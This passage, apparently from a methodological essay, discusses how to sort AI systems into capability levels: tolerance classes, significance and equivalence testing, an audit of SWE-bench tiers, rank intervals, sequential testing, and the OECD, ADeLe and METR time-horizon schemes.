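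The end a tester starts from also determines which new systems can change the existing classes. When the tester cuts from the top, a new system can affect only the systems below it, but new AI systems often enter at the top. A system scoring 92 would take A into its class and leave B with C and D with E. If the tester cut from the bottom, the new system would join A and the other classes would stay the same. A list that needs to stay stable as new systems are released should therefore be cut from the bottom, provided that the weakest systems in the pool don't change.

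### Tiers by the longest chain

Some tests show only which systems clearly beat which others, without giving scores. A tester can still sort the systems into tiers by finding the longest chain of clear wins that leads down to each system. The system's tier is the number of systems in that chain, including itself. In the example, one system clearly beats another if it scores more than 4 points higher. Nothing clearly beats A or B, so both are in tier 1. A clearly beats C and D, so they are in tier 2. E is in tier 3 because A clearly beats C and C clearly beats E, and F is in tier 4 because E clearly beats F.

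These are the same classes that cutting from the top produced. The two methods always agree when there is a single score and a fixed tolerance. Members of one class are all alike, so a chain in which each system clearly beats the next can include at most one system from each class. For any given system, there is also a chain that includes one system from every higher class and ends with the given system, because the best system in each class clearly beats everything in the classes below.

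Without a single score, sharing a tier tells us less about how similar two systems are. Suppose one system clearly beats another if it solves everything the other solves and at least one more task. A strong programmer solves five programming tasks, a weak programmer solves three of those, and a chemist solves five chemistry tasks. If the tester counts from the top, the strong programmer and the chemist are both in tier 1 because no system clearly beats either of them, although they solve no task in common. If the tester counts from the bottom, the chemist shares the lowest tier with the weak programmer. The chemist's position depends on the direction of counting because there is no evidence about how chemistry compares with programming.

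The method also requires that superiority never goes round in a circle, because there would then be no longest chain to count.

### Which rule to use

For a product list, cutting from the top is probably best. Most buyers want to know which systems are about as good as the best one, and the top class contains exactly those. The classes change when a better system comes out, but so does the answer to the buyer's question, and a publisher can update the list. If the publisher has only pairwise results, grouping systems into tiers by the longest chain serves a similar purpose, though systems in the same tier may not be interchangeable.

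Researchers can usually accept overlap, so the largest groups of mutually alike systems suit them better. Readers can recover every alike pair if a paper reports AB, BC, CD, DE and F, but if it reports only AB, CD, E and F, they can't tell that B and C are alike. Researchers should also publish the solved tasks so that readers can check whether the members of a group share any skill. Chain joining can also help find gaps in a collection, as long as nobody treats the resulting classes as levels.

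But when a regulator sets a threshold, a system's legal obligations shouldn't depend on what other companies release. Suppose a regulator decides that C, which scores 84, is capable enough to need safeguards, and wants to cover D as well because D is alike to C. Cutting from the top puts C and D in the same level at first, but a new system scoring 92 would move D down to E's level and exempt it from the safeguards. Cutting from the bottom puts C and D in different levels from the start. Chain joining covers D but also E, and it would cover F once G was added.

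The regulator would do better to use a fixed score as the threshold. A threshold of 80, one tolerance below C, covers C and every system that is better than C or similar to it. This includes D but not E. E's similarity to D is no reason to cover it, because the concern was about systems like C. Like any dividing line, a fixed threshold still separates some similar systems, such as those scoring 80 and 79. But it classifies each system by its own results, whatever else is in the pool, much as the measuring systems that Masolo describes classify an object by comparing it with fixed reference objects.

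## Grouping systems from a limited number of test results

Every rule for forming levels starts from a list of which systems are alike. In practice, a tester has results on perhaps a few hundred tasks, often from a single attempt at each, and luck affects every score. A common shortcut is to treat two systems as equal if their scores don't differ significantly. This is a mistake, and it makes the levels depend on how much testing was done.

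McNemar's test is the usual way to compare two systems that have attempted the same tasks. It counts only the tasks that exactly one system solved, since the others favour neither. If the systems are equally good, each of these tasks is like a fair coin toss between them. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

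Suppose A and B attempt 20 tasks. A solves eight that B fails, and B solves two that A fails, so A's score is 30 percentage points higher. Ten flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant. Ten disagreements are too few to settle whether the systems differ. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which concerns compressed models that supposedly perform as well as the originals, points out that a small enough test can't detect any difference.

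"Not significantly different" also isn't transitive. Suppose that on 500 tasks A solves 390, B solves 380 and C solves 370. A and B have different results on 60 tasks, of which A solves 35 and B solves 25, so p is about 0.25. B and C also have different results on 60 tasks, of which B solves 35 and C solves 25, so p is the same. A and C have different results on 70 tasks, of which A solves 45 and C solves 25, so p is about 0.02, and they are the only pair that differs significantly.

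This resembles a tolerance on total scores, except that its size depends on the number of tasks and disagreements instead of being chosen. With 60 disagreements in 500 tasks, a gap has to reach about 3 percentage points to be significant, while with 600 disagreements in 5,000 tasks, about 1 percentage point is enough.

### Proving that two systems are close

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that two systems are similar. The tester first states a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The tester then tries to reject this assumption with two one-sided tests, one in each direction. In the usual version, the tester may call the systems equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely inside the margin.

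Suppose two systems have equal scores on 500 tasks but disagree on 60 of them. The standard error of the difference in scores is √60/500, or about 1.5 points, so the 90% interval extends about 2.5 points either way. The tester can conclude that the systems are equivalent within 3 points, but not within 2. Showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 810 tasks with the same rate of disagreement.

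A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) introduces a set of puzzles in English and Korean and compares each model's scores in the two languages. On the puzzles with matching versions, four models did significantly better in one language than the other, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin.

The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. A small change in the margin can change which systems count as equivalent. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of model variants were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in prediction error, and all ten were equivalent at 0.03.

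The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any pair of systems will pass if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its comparisons would have met, but treats these margins only as limits on how large the difference could be, not as findings of equivalence.

To show that a whole group is equivalent, the tester has to test every pair. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes such a design for eight models, with 28 pairs, a margin of 5 points fixed in advance, and checks at 3 and 7 points. If every pair passes, the claim about the group needs no further correction for the number of tests. This is because if the claim is false, at least one pair differs by the margin or more, and that pair would pass at most 5% of the time.

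Even proven equivalence isn't transitive, so a tester can't infer that two systems are equivalent because each is equivalent to a third. Suppose the true success rates of A, B and C on some kind of task are 80%, 77% and 74%, and the equivalence margin is 5 points. If the tester uses 10,000 tasks and each pair of systems gets different results on 12% of them, the 90% interval for each difference in success rate extends only about 0.6 points either way. The tester can then prove that A is equivalent to B, that B is equivalent to C, and that A is not equivalent to C. More tasks would only make all three results more certain.

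Drug regulators face the same problem. For a generic drug, the 90% confidence intervals for total exposure and peak concentration in the blood must normally fall within 80–125% of the original's values. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations* notes that regulators don't require tests comparing generics with each other, so two approved generics could in theory "drift" apart. If one gives 88% of the original's peak and another gives 113%, the ratio between them is about 78%. *Generics in transplantation medicine* compared three generic versions of a transplant drug and estimated a ratio of 77% between the peaks of two of them. Such differences may be uncommon, however. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* cites an analysis of 120 studies in which about nine in ten comparisons between generics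 met the standard.

### The SWE-bench audit

SWE-bench measures how well a system fixes real problems reported in open-source software, using the software's own tests to check each fix. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 254 submissions made to four versions of the benchmark between 2023 and 2025.

The two leading systems each solved 396 of 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, the main version. The audit team used McNemar's test to compare each system in the top thirty with the one just below it, and did the same on the other versions.

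| Version | Tasks | Systems compared | Gap between best and worst | Adjacent pairs | Significantly different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 points | 29 | 0 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 21.1 points | 29 | 0 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 points | 11 | 0 |
| Test | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 points | 23 | 14 |

On Verified, the smallest p-value for any adjacent pair was 0.545. Systems up to five places apart weren't significantly different either.

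The Test version has more tasks, but its systems are also much further apart, with scores from 0.2% to 52.6%. The extra tasks alone would not have been enough to separate the leaders on Verified. A typical adjacent pair among those leaders differs by one in the number of tasks solved and has different outcomes on 61 tasks. On 2,294 similar tasks, the pair would differ by about 5 tasks solved, and the difference would have to be about 33 to be significant.

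Liu and colleagues estimate how many tasks would be enough. If one system solves b tasks that the other fails, and fails c that the other solves, the benchmark has to grow by a factor of about

k = 1.96² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

With 54 disagreements and a gap of two tasks, k is about 52, so roughly 26,000 tasks would be needed. If the disagreements split less evenly, say 60% to 40%, about 900 tasks would be enough. New tasks are therefore most useful when they tend to favour one of the two systems.

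The team formed tiers by working down the ranking and starting a new tier at the first system that differed significantly from the current tier's top system. The tiers contained 8, 12 and 10 systems.

Some separations could be due to chance, because the top thirty systems form 435 pairs. If all thirty were equally good, about 20 pairs might still differ significantly at the 5% level. Holm's correction requires stronger evidence for each pair, which keeps the chance of even one false separation below 5%. It reduced the number of significantly different pairs from 194 to 41, which made the tiers broader, leaving two groups of 19 and 11. The correction therefore puts weaker systems in the leaders' tier, which matters to a regulator who sees it as the cautious option.

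Liu and colleagues explicitly do not treat the systems in a tier as equivalent, and they set no equivalence margin. A rough calculation from their figures puts the 90% interval for the difference between a typical adjacent pair at about −2.4 to 2.8 points, so the pair would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. But the best and worst systems in the top tier are 14 tasks apart. If their results also differ on about 60 tasks, the interval runs from 0.3 to 5.3 points, so one could be 5 points better than the other despite sharing a tier.

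### Which tasks the leading systems solve

The ten leading systems all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 distinguish between any of them. Only 36 tasks distinguish the top two. Across all 134 submissions to Verified, 94% of the tasks distinguish at least one system from another. How finely a benchmark can sort systems therefore depends on which systems are compared.

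Removing the tasks that don't distinguish the leading systems doesn't help to separate them. The team rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that distinguish at least some of the top twenty. The gap between the best and the worst grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no adjacent pair was significantly different, because McNemar's test ignores tasks on which both systems do the same. A tolerance in percentage points is less robust to this change. Two systems that are ten tasks apart differ by 2 points on 500 tasks and, if all ten remain, by 4.8 points on 209, so a tolerance of 4 points would group them on the full set but not on the reduced one.

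The solved sets are also largely nested. For each pair, the team calculated the share of the weaker system's solved tasks that the stronger one also solved. Among the 16 systems that solved at least 370 tasks, the median was 0.935, compared with 0.774 if each system's successes had fallen on tasks at random. A median above this baseline is unsurprising, because some tasks are easier for every system. Still, a scale of capability requires nesting, and these systems come much closer to it than the ring of four systems in the earlier example.

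The nesting is incomplete, because each of the top two systems solved 18 tasks that the other failed. Their scores are identical, but a tester who compares the sets of tasks they solved will put them in different classes.

### The same model in different software

An entry on SWE-bench combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and controls what it does next. Teams had submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nine scaffolds, and its results ranged from 168 to 317 solved tasks. That is a range of 29.8 percentage points, more than three times the spread across the top thirty entries. For Claude Sonnet 4, with eight scaffolds, the range was 19.8 percentage points.

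Which of two scaffolds performs better can depend on the model. The scaffolds Agentless and EPAM's AI/Run changed places depending on whether the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, and the difference between them shifted by 75.5 tasks. AutoCodeRover and AI/Run also changed places, with a shift of 83 tasks. In six of nine such comparisons, each with two scaffolds and two models, the advantage of one scaffold over the other depended significantly on the model after Holm's correction. A tester therefore can't work out a model's level by subtracting a fixed amount for the scaffold.

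These comparisons are observational. Teams chose their own models and scaffolds and put different amounts of work into them, so the figures don't isolate the software's effect. But the comparisons are a strong reason to assign levels to complete systems, as the behavioural definition does. The leaderboard makes that difficult, because only 61 of the 134 entries on Verified named a single model in a usable form.

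In five cases, a team submitted the same scaffold and model more than once, and the results differed by 13 to 116 tasks, with a median of 27. The scores in the entire top tier span only 14 tasks. Scaffold changes probably explain some of the variation between repeated submissions, but the significance tests used one run per submission, so they don't account for chance differences between runs.

### From pairs to a range of ranks

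Tiers don't show how uncertain each system's position is. A rank interval gives the range of places a system could plausibly hold. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) constructs one by counting how many other systems are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, after correcting for multiple tests. If three of thirty systems are significantly better than system A and ten are significantly worse, A ranks somewhere from 4th to 20th.

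A popular alternative is the bootstrap, in which the analyst ranks the systems again on many resampled sets of tasks. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks about 98% of the time when no systems were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Intervals from pairwise tests contained the true ranks about 98% of the time even with ties. The ordinary bootstrap therefore has a serious weakness for finding levels, because the tester is looking for ties.

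Methods like these usually assume that the tester fixes the number of tasks in advance and looks at the results once. In practice, people watch results come in and stop when the ranking seems clear. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models on 2,000 tasks. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked one model above another in about 3–4% of runs when the tester looked only at the end. With 200 looks, they did so at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. Each look is another chance to see a false difference between models, and a tester who stops when the ranking seems clear is likely to stop at one.

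### Bets on every pair

Khosravi and Huo's method allows the results to be checked any number of times as they come in. It starts with imaginary bets on statements such as "A is better than B". Five gamblers start with one unit of money each. On every task, one stakes 3% of their current money, and the others stake 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% of theirs. If A solves a task that B fails, the gambler who stakes 25% gains 25%, and if B solves it and A fails, they lose 25%. Nothing changes if both solve the task or both fail.

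The gamblers' average holding measures the evidence that A is better. After 30 tasks that only A solved and ten that only B solved, the average is about 49 units. If A is no better than B, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the average ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks the results.

For a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks, the payouts also depend on which tasks remain. If A is five tasks ahead but isn't better over the whole list, B must beat A by at least five on the remaining tasks. Another success for A would then be more surprising, so the bet on A pays more.

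Next, the method eliminates orderings. Three systems have 13 possible orderings, including ties. For each ordering, the method averages the holdings from all the bets that should fail if that ordering is true. It permanently discards the ordering once the average reaches 20 (for a 5% error rate).

Suppose the bet that A is better than C stands at 150 units, A over B at 5, B over C at 8, and the three reverse bets at almost nothing. Eight of the orderings don't place A above C. For each of them, the 150 is evidence against the ordering and is averaged with at most five other bets, so the average is at least 25 and the ordering is eliminated. The other five orderings all place A above C, so the method certifies that A is better than C. It certifies nothing about B, because these five orderings place B in different positions.

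Checking every ordering becomes impractical beyond about eight systems, which already have 545,835 possible orderings. Khosravi and Huo therefore also provide a faster rule, which may certify slightly less. In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, the full method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

Finally, the method assigns each system to a tier based on the longest chain of certified superiority above it. In the example, A and B are in tier 1 and C is in tier 2. B is in the top tier only because no system has been shown to be better than B. B hasn't been shown to be better than C either. The method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that every system in tier s truly ranks s-th or lower. It doesn't guarantee that the members of a tier are close, or that each is better than everything in the tier below.

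### How the number of tiers changes

Khosravi and Huo applied the method to results from 395 language models in a January 2024 snapshot of a public leaderboard. They revealed the tasks in random order and averaged over 50 orders.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tiers among top 20, halfway | Tiers among all 395, halfway | Tiers among all 395, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 3.0 | 21.2 | 225 |
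| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 3.2 | 20.4 | 165 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 124 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 53 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 69 |

The number of tiers depends on which models are in the pool, even when the pool's size stays the same. Halfway through MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the twenty best models formed 3.0 tiers, while twenty models spread evenly through the ranking formed 11.2.

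The number of tiers on MMLU rose from 21 to 225 partly because of the extra tasks and partly because the method treats the 14,042 tasks as everything the tester wants to know about. Once a system has attempted them all, its score on the list is known exactly, so nearly every difference in score becomes a difference in tier. A standard method that treats the same tasks as a sample from a larger supply found only 26 tiers after all the tasks had been attempted. Both numbers can be right, because the first describes performance on these tasks and the second describes performance on the larger supply, but neither is the number of capability levels among the 395 models.

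The method also needs a pool that is fixed from the start. Khosravi and Huo don't extend the method to a public list that adds each new AI system as it comes out.

### The winner's curse

The system at the top of a leaderboard usually owes its place partly to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%. On 500 tasks, the winner scored 51.5% on average, but its true rate averaged only 50.3%. The worse model won 43% of the time. The paper also estimates that luck added 0.9 points to the scores of the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, and it adjusts both from 79.2% to 78.3%. A leader that scores just above the threshold for a level may therefore belong below it.

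Xu and colleagues also form tiers, using a bootstrap designed to handle ties. Each resample draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains (268 instead of 500 for Verified), so that small observed gaps between tied systems aren't mistaken for real ones. For each system, they find a range that covers at least 80% of the ranks it received. They then go down the leaderboard and add a system to the current tier only if at least one rank falls within its range and the range of every system already in the tier. This prevents a chain of overlapping ranges from joining systems that have no plausible rank in common.

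The top tier on Verified contained 13 of 173 systems, all of whose ranges included rank 6. With ranges that covered 90%, 95% and 99% of the ranks, the tier grew to 15, 24 and 29 systems. The size of the top tier varied widely on other benchmarks. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks, 19 of 81 models shared the top tier, while on WildBench, with 988 tasks, two of 63 did.

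Xu and colleagues prove that their method finds the true tiers when given enough tasks, but the proof assumes that all systems in a tier have exactly the same true score and that there are gaps between tiers. If true scores form a nearly continuous series, no such tiers exist. Xu and colleagues call the assumption an idealisation and describe their reported tiers as unresolved rankings, not as groups of equal systems.

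### Groups that split as tests are added

The top tier on SWE-bench Verified contained 8 systems by one method, 19 after a correction, and from 13 to 29 by another. The two teams used different snapshots of the leaderboard, but the best score in both was 396 out of 500. Most of the variation comes from how much evidence each method requires to separate two systems. Tiers that group systems a method couldn't separate therefore depend on the evidence as well as on the systems.

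Such tiers can also split when the systems haven't changed. Suppose two systems truly solve 78% and 77% of tasks of some kind, and on 12% of the tasks one succeeds where the other fails. With 500 tasks, a significance test will usually miss the difference between them. With about 4,600, it has a roughly even chance of detecting it, and with many more it almost certainly will. If the tiers carried legal obligations, a company could gain or lose obligations because someone else had added tasks to the test.

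Testing for equivalence within a fixed margin keeps the tester from mistaking a shortage of tasks for similarity. With a margin of 3 points, more tasks make it easier to show that these two systems are alike. A pair counts as alike if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin, different if the interval lies entirely outside it, and undecided otherwise. More tasks gradually settle the undecided pairs, except any that differ by almost exactly the margin. The tester can then check the settled pairs for broken triples and forbidden patterns.

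## Setting levels by fixed tasks and reference points

Broken triples can't arise if a tester compares each system with the same fixed standards instead of comparing systems with one another. A standard is any requirement that a system either meets or doesn't, such as solving a particular task or scoring at least 80% on a particular test. Two systems A and B are alike if M(A) = M(B), where M(A) is the set of standards that A meets.

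- M(A) = M(A), so the relation is reflexive.
- If M(A) = M(B), then M(B) = M(A), so it is symmetric.
- If M(A) = M(B) and M(B) = M(C), then all three are the same set, so M(A) = M(C) and the relation is transitive.

The proof works for any standards and any number of systems. Comparing solved sets is the special case in which every task is a standard. That put nearly every system in a class of its own, so useful levels must be based on only a few standards. For example, with standards at 50% and 65%, the earlier systems that score 60% and 64% meet only the lower standard, while the one that scores 68% meets both, which gives two classes. A new system that scores 66% joins the higher class, and the existing systems stay in their classes. Under most rules that group systems by comparing them with each other, adding the new system could have changed how the existing ones were grouped.

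### A set of standard weights

In *Transitive indistinguishability and approximate measurement with standard finite ratio-scale representations*, Suppes (2006) worked out this idea for weighing. He started from the observation that people who weigh things against a standard set sort them into separate classes, which makes "can't tell apart" transitive. Most earlier theory, including his own paper with Scott on semiorders, had treated it as intransitive.

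Suppose the standard set consists of identical weights of 0.1 g. An object that outweighs 19 of them but not 20 lies between 1.9 g and 2.0 g. Suppes calls this its minimal interval. His axioms describe what happens on a balance with two pans, and the transitivity proof rests mainly on these:

- an object never exactly balances a set of standard weights, so one pan always goes down;
- if one object outweighs some standard weights and those outweigh another object, the first object outweighs the second;
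- if one object outweighs another, some set of standard weights lies between them;
- every object has a minimal interval.

Suppose neither a nor b outweighs the other. If a's interval were higher than b's, the standard weights at the top of b's interval would lie between the two objects, so a would outweigh b. Since it doesn't, a's interval isn't higher, and by the same argument neither is b's, so they share an interval. Conversely, if two objects share an interval, no standard weights lie between them, so neither outweighs the other. Two objects are therefore indistinguishable exactly when they share an interval. Each object has only one interval, so if a is indistinguishable from b, and b from c, then a is indistinguishable from c.

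The axiom that some standard always lies between unequal objects is strong. It would be false on a sensitive balance that showed an object of 1.99 g outweighing one of 1.91 g with no standard between them. Suppes's theory is for situations in which nobody can measure more finely than the interval. AI testers often can, since a direct comparison on the same tasks may separate two systems at the same level. They then have to either ignore that result when they assign levels or add another standard.

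Suppes also assumes that the standard weights are exact. The equivalent for AI is to assume that the tasks and answer keys are correct and stay the same. A task whose answer has leaked into training data is like a weight that somebody has filed down. Systems still pass or fail it, but a pass no longer means what it did before the leak.

### What fixed standards cost

Somebody has to choose the boundaries, and any boundary separates some near-identical objects. A boundary at 2.0 g separates objects weighing 1.99 g and 2.01 g but keeps objects weighing 1.91 g and 1.99 g together, although the second pair differs by four times as much.

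Noise makes this worse. Suppose a level requires a score of 80% on 500 tasks, and a system would solve 80.5% of such tasks in the long run. On a fresh set of 500 tasks, it will score below 80% about 37% of the time, and two such tests will give it different levels about 46% of the time. A system with a long-run rate of 85% would fall short only about once in a thousand tests, so the problem is confined to systems near a boundary. The classes are transitive in every test, including those that put the system in the wrong class, because transitivity follows from the definition. It is therefore no evidence that the levels are accurate.

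A tester can reduce the harm by reporting "undecided" whenever the confidence interval includes the boundary. A regulator could then treat undecided systems as if they had reached the level.

### Three schemes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes five levels for each of nine abilities in its *Overview of current AI capabilities*. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that rates how much of each of a set of abilities a task demands, then finds the demand at which a system starts to fail. *Nature* published a revised version of this preprint in April 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long people need to complete them.

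| | OECD indicators | ADeLe | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests and competitions where they exist, expert judgement elsewhere | Right and wrong answers to 16,108 questions | Success and failure on software tasks, with six runs per task |
| Boundaries | Five written descriptions for each ability | Six grades of demand, from 0 to 5+, on each of 18 scales | None, until somebody picks some lengths of time |
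| Main assumptions | The descriptions get harder from level to level, and having most aspects of a level is enough | The grades reflect difficulty for AI, and success falls smoothly as they rise | Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, and success falls smoothly with length |

### Levels that experts assign

Level 1 on an OECD scale covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. In November 2024, experts rated the best AI at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence. These ratings are two years old, and the OECD had planned a first update for early 2026, so they are more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to current systems.

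According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, about 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The review checked whether the scales make sense to specialists, but it doesn't show how often separate raters would put the same system at the same level. Such agreement matters a great deal for abilities like creativity that have no formal tests.

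To reach a level, a system must reliably have "most aspects" of the level's description. Language models reached level 3 for language on this basis, despite weak analytical reasoning and a tendency to make things up. Each system gets one level per scale, so "same level" is transitive, but the members of a level may have little in common. If a description lists five aspects and three are enough, two systems at the level may share only one of them, and a larger group may share none, as in Goodman's imperfect communities. The OECD gives an example from social interaction, where GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2. GPT-4o had a strong memory for social information but no body, while AIBO had a body and basic perception but could solve only much simpler problems.

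The published ratings also describe the state of the art in each ability, so no single system has to match all of them. The example of level 3 creativity is AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while language models were typically at level 2.

These levels are mostly behavioural classes, since nobody estimates a hidden trait. The exceptions are descriptions like level 3 for knowledge, which requires learning "through distributed representations". This requirement concerns how a system works inside, so Block's lookup machine could not meet it, whatever answers it gave.

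### Levels of demand

Each of ADeLe's 18 rubrics describes the grades of one demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, with three example questions per grade. A puzzle about what somebody falsely believes might get 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o grade all 16,108 questions, which came from 20 existing benchmarks. To check the grades, they had five people rate a sample. Agreement among the five averaged 0.83, on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's grades correlated with the group's agreed grades at 0.86 on average.

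To score a system on one scale, the analyst keeps only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being scored, so that a failure is more likely to come from that demand. The analyst then calculates the success rate at each grade, fits an S-shaped curve, and takes the point where it crosses 50% as the score. For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and natural science, this left 3,785 questions and gave a score of 4.3. The model's average accuracy on those questions was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40%, but wouldn't change the success rate at any grade, so the score would still be 4.3. The score also doesn't depend on other systems' results, as it would in item response theory, where the analyst estimates the difficulty of each task from the results of all the systems tested.

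The main evidence for the scales is that they help with prediction. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on new tasks, better than traditional methods. Accuracy alone can make a method look better than it is, since always predicting success is right 80% of the time for a system that solves 80% of tasks. In the preprint, the best predictions come from a classifier trained on a system's results and the full set of demands. These predictions therefore support the grading of tasks more directly than they support a single score such as 4.3.

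The score only summarises observed successes and failures, although Zhou and colleagues treat it as an inferred property of the system, which is how people usually talk about a hidden trait. A tester can therefore group all systems scoring between 4 and 5 without assuming that such a trait exists. The grouping has to use only one or a few of the 18 scales, because sorting systems into six bands on all of them would allow about 10¹⁴ profiles, and nearly every system would again be in a group of its own.

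### What a grade means for people

Each step up in ADeLe's grades is also supposed to mean, as a rule of thumb, that a tenth as many people in the world would succeed. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested this with human results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. No test samples the whole world, so they asked language models to estimate the world's success rate on each question from the test-takers' results.

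They then estimated the real factor for each scale. It was about 32 for volume (roughly, how long a task takes), 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition and 5.1 for knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning it was about 1, so questions with high grades were hardly harder for people than questions with low ones. For modelling other minds, the questions with higher grades even appeared easier, probably because there were too few of them. If these estimates are right, far fewer people reach "level 4" on some scales than on others.

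The estimates for the whole world are probably not precise. Romero and colleagues checked the method by having language models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as younger people. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the predictions correlated with the true results at 0.92 to 0.98. On TIMSS, the correlations were only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroup's unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the models' adjustment made the ordering of questions less accurate. Adjusting from a sample to the whole world is also a bigger step than adjusting from a subgroup to its own sample.

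### Levels of task length

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times as each task's length. It then fits a curve for each AI system:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted to the system's results. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half, so log₂ t = α/β. With α = 3.5, β = 0.5 and t in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, and the system would solve about 73% of 32-minute tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI spends on it.

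The longest horizon of any system doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and METR (2026) got the same figure after enlarging its set of tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that even the enlarged set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research and development were still rising fast but had become harder to measure.

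Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a regulator had set boundaries at 8 and 40 hours, that interval would have covered three levels. METR (2026) describes a correction to the statistical model that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Errors in the human times also affect the estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in those times as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. This stability helps in measuring how fast AI is improving, but it is little help to a developer whose obligations depend on which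 side of a boundary one system falls.

Human time predicts AI success well on these tasks overall. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The curve they fitted is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Longer tasks in that range are only slightly harder for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They also cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of paid work in which human time predicted AI success poorly.

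A system's time horizon is defined by its behaviour, as the length of task it solves half the time, but METR's estimates of it are closer to a hidden trait. METR's equation is the item response formula with the logarithm of the task's length (log₂ t) in place of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model that estimates each task's difficulty partly from the AI results, then rescaled the systems' estimated abilities to hours and minutes. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the new model's own time horizons did. For systems with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes, METR's figure may therefore be a better guide to general ability on the tasks than to the length of task the system solves half the time.

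### When the rungs are out of order

Unless meeting one standard guarantees meeting every lower one, five standards allow 32 patterns of passes and failures, and the tester needs a rule to turn a pattern into a level. People tend to assume that guarantee, which would leave only six possible patterns, from meeting none of the standards to meeting all five.

Suppose A meets standards 1, 2 and 3, while B meets 1, 2 and 5.

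| Rule for the level | A | B | Higher system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest standard met | 3 | 5 | B |
| Highest standard met with none missed below it | 3 | 2 | A |
| Number of standards met | 3 | 3 | Neither |

Every rule sorts systems into separate classes by giving each system exactly one number, but the rules disagree completely about which system is more capable. The highest standard met suits a regulator who worries about what a system might do at its best. Someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it needs the highest level for which the system also meets every lower standard. The OECD's "most aspects" rule is closest to counting the standards met, although it counts aspects within a single level.

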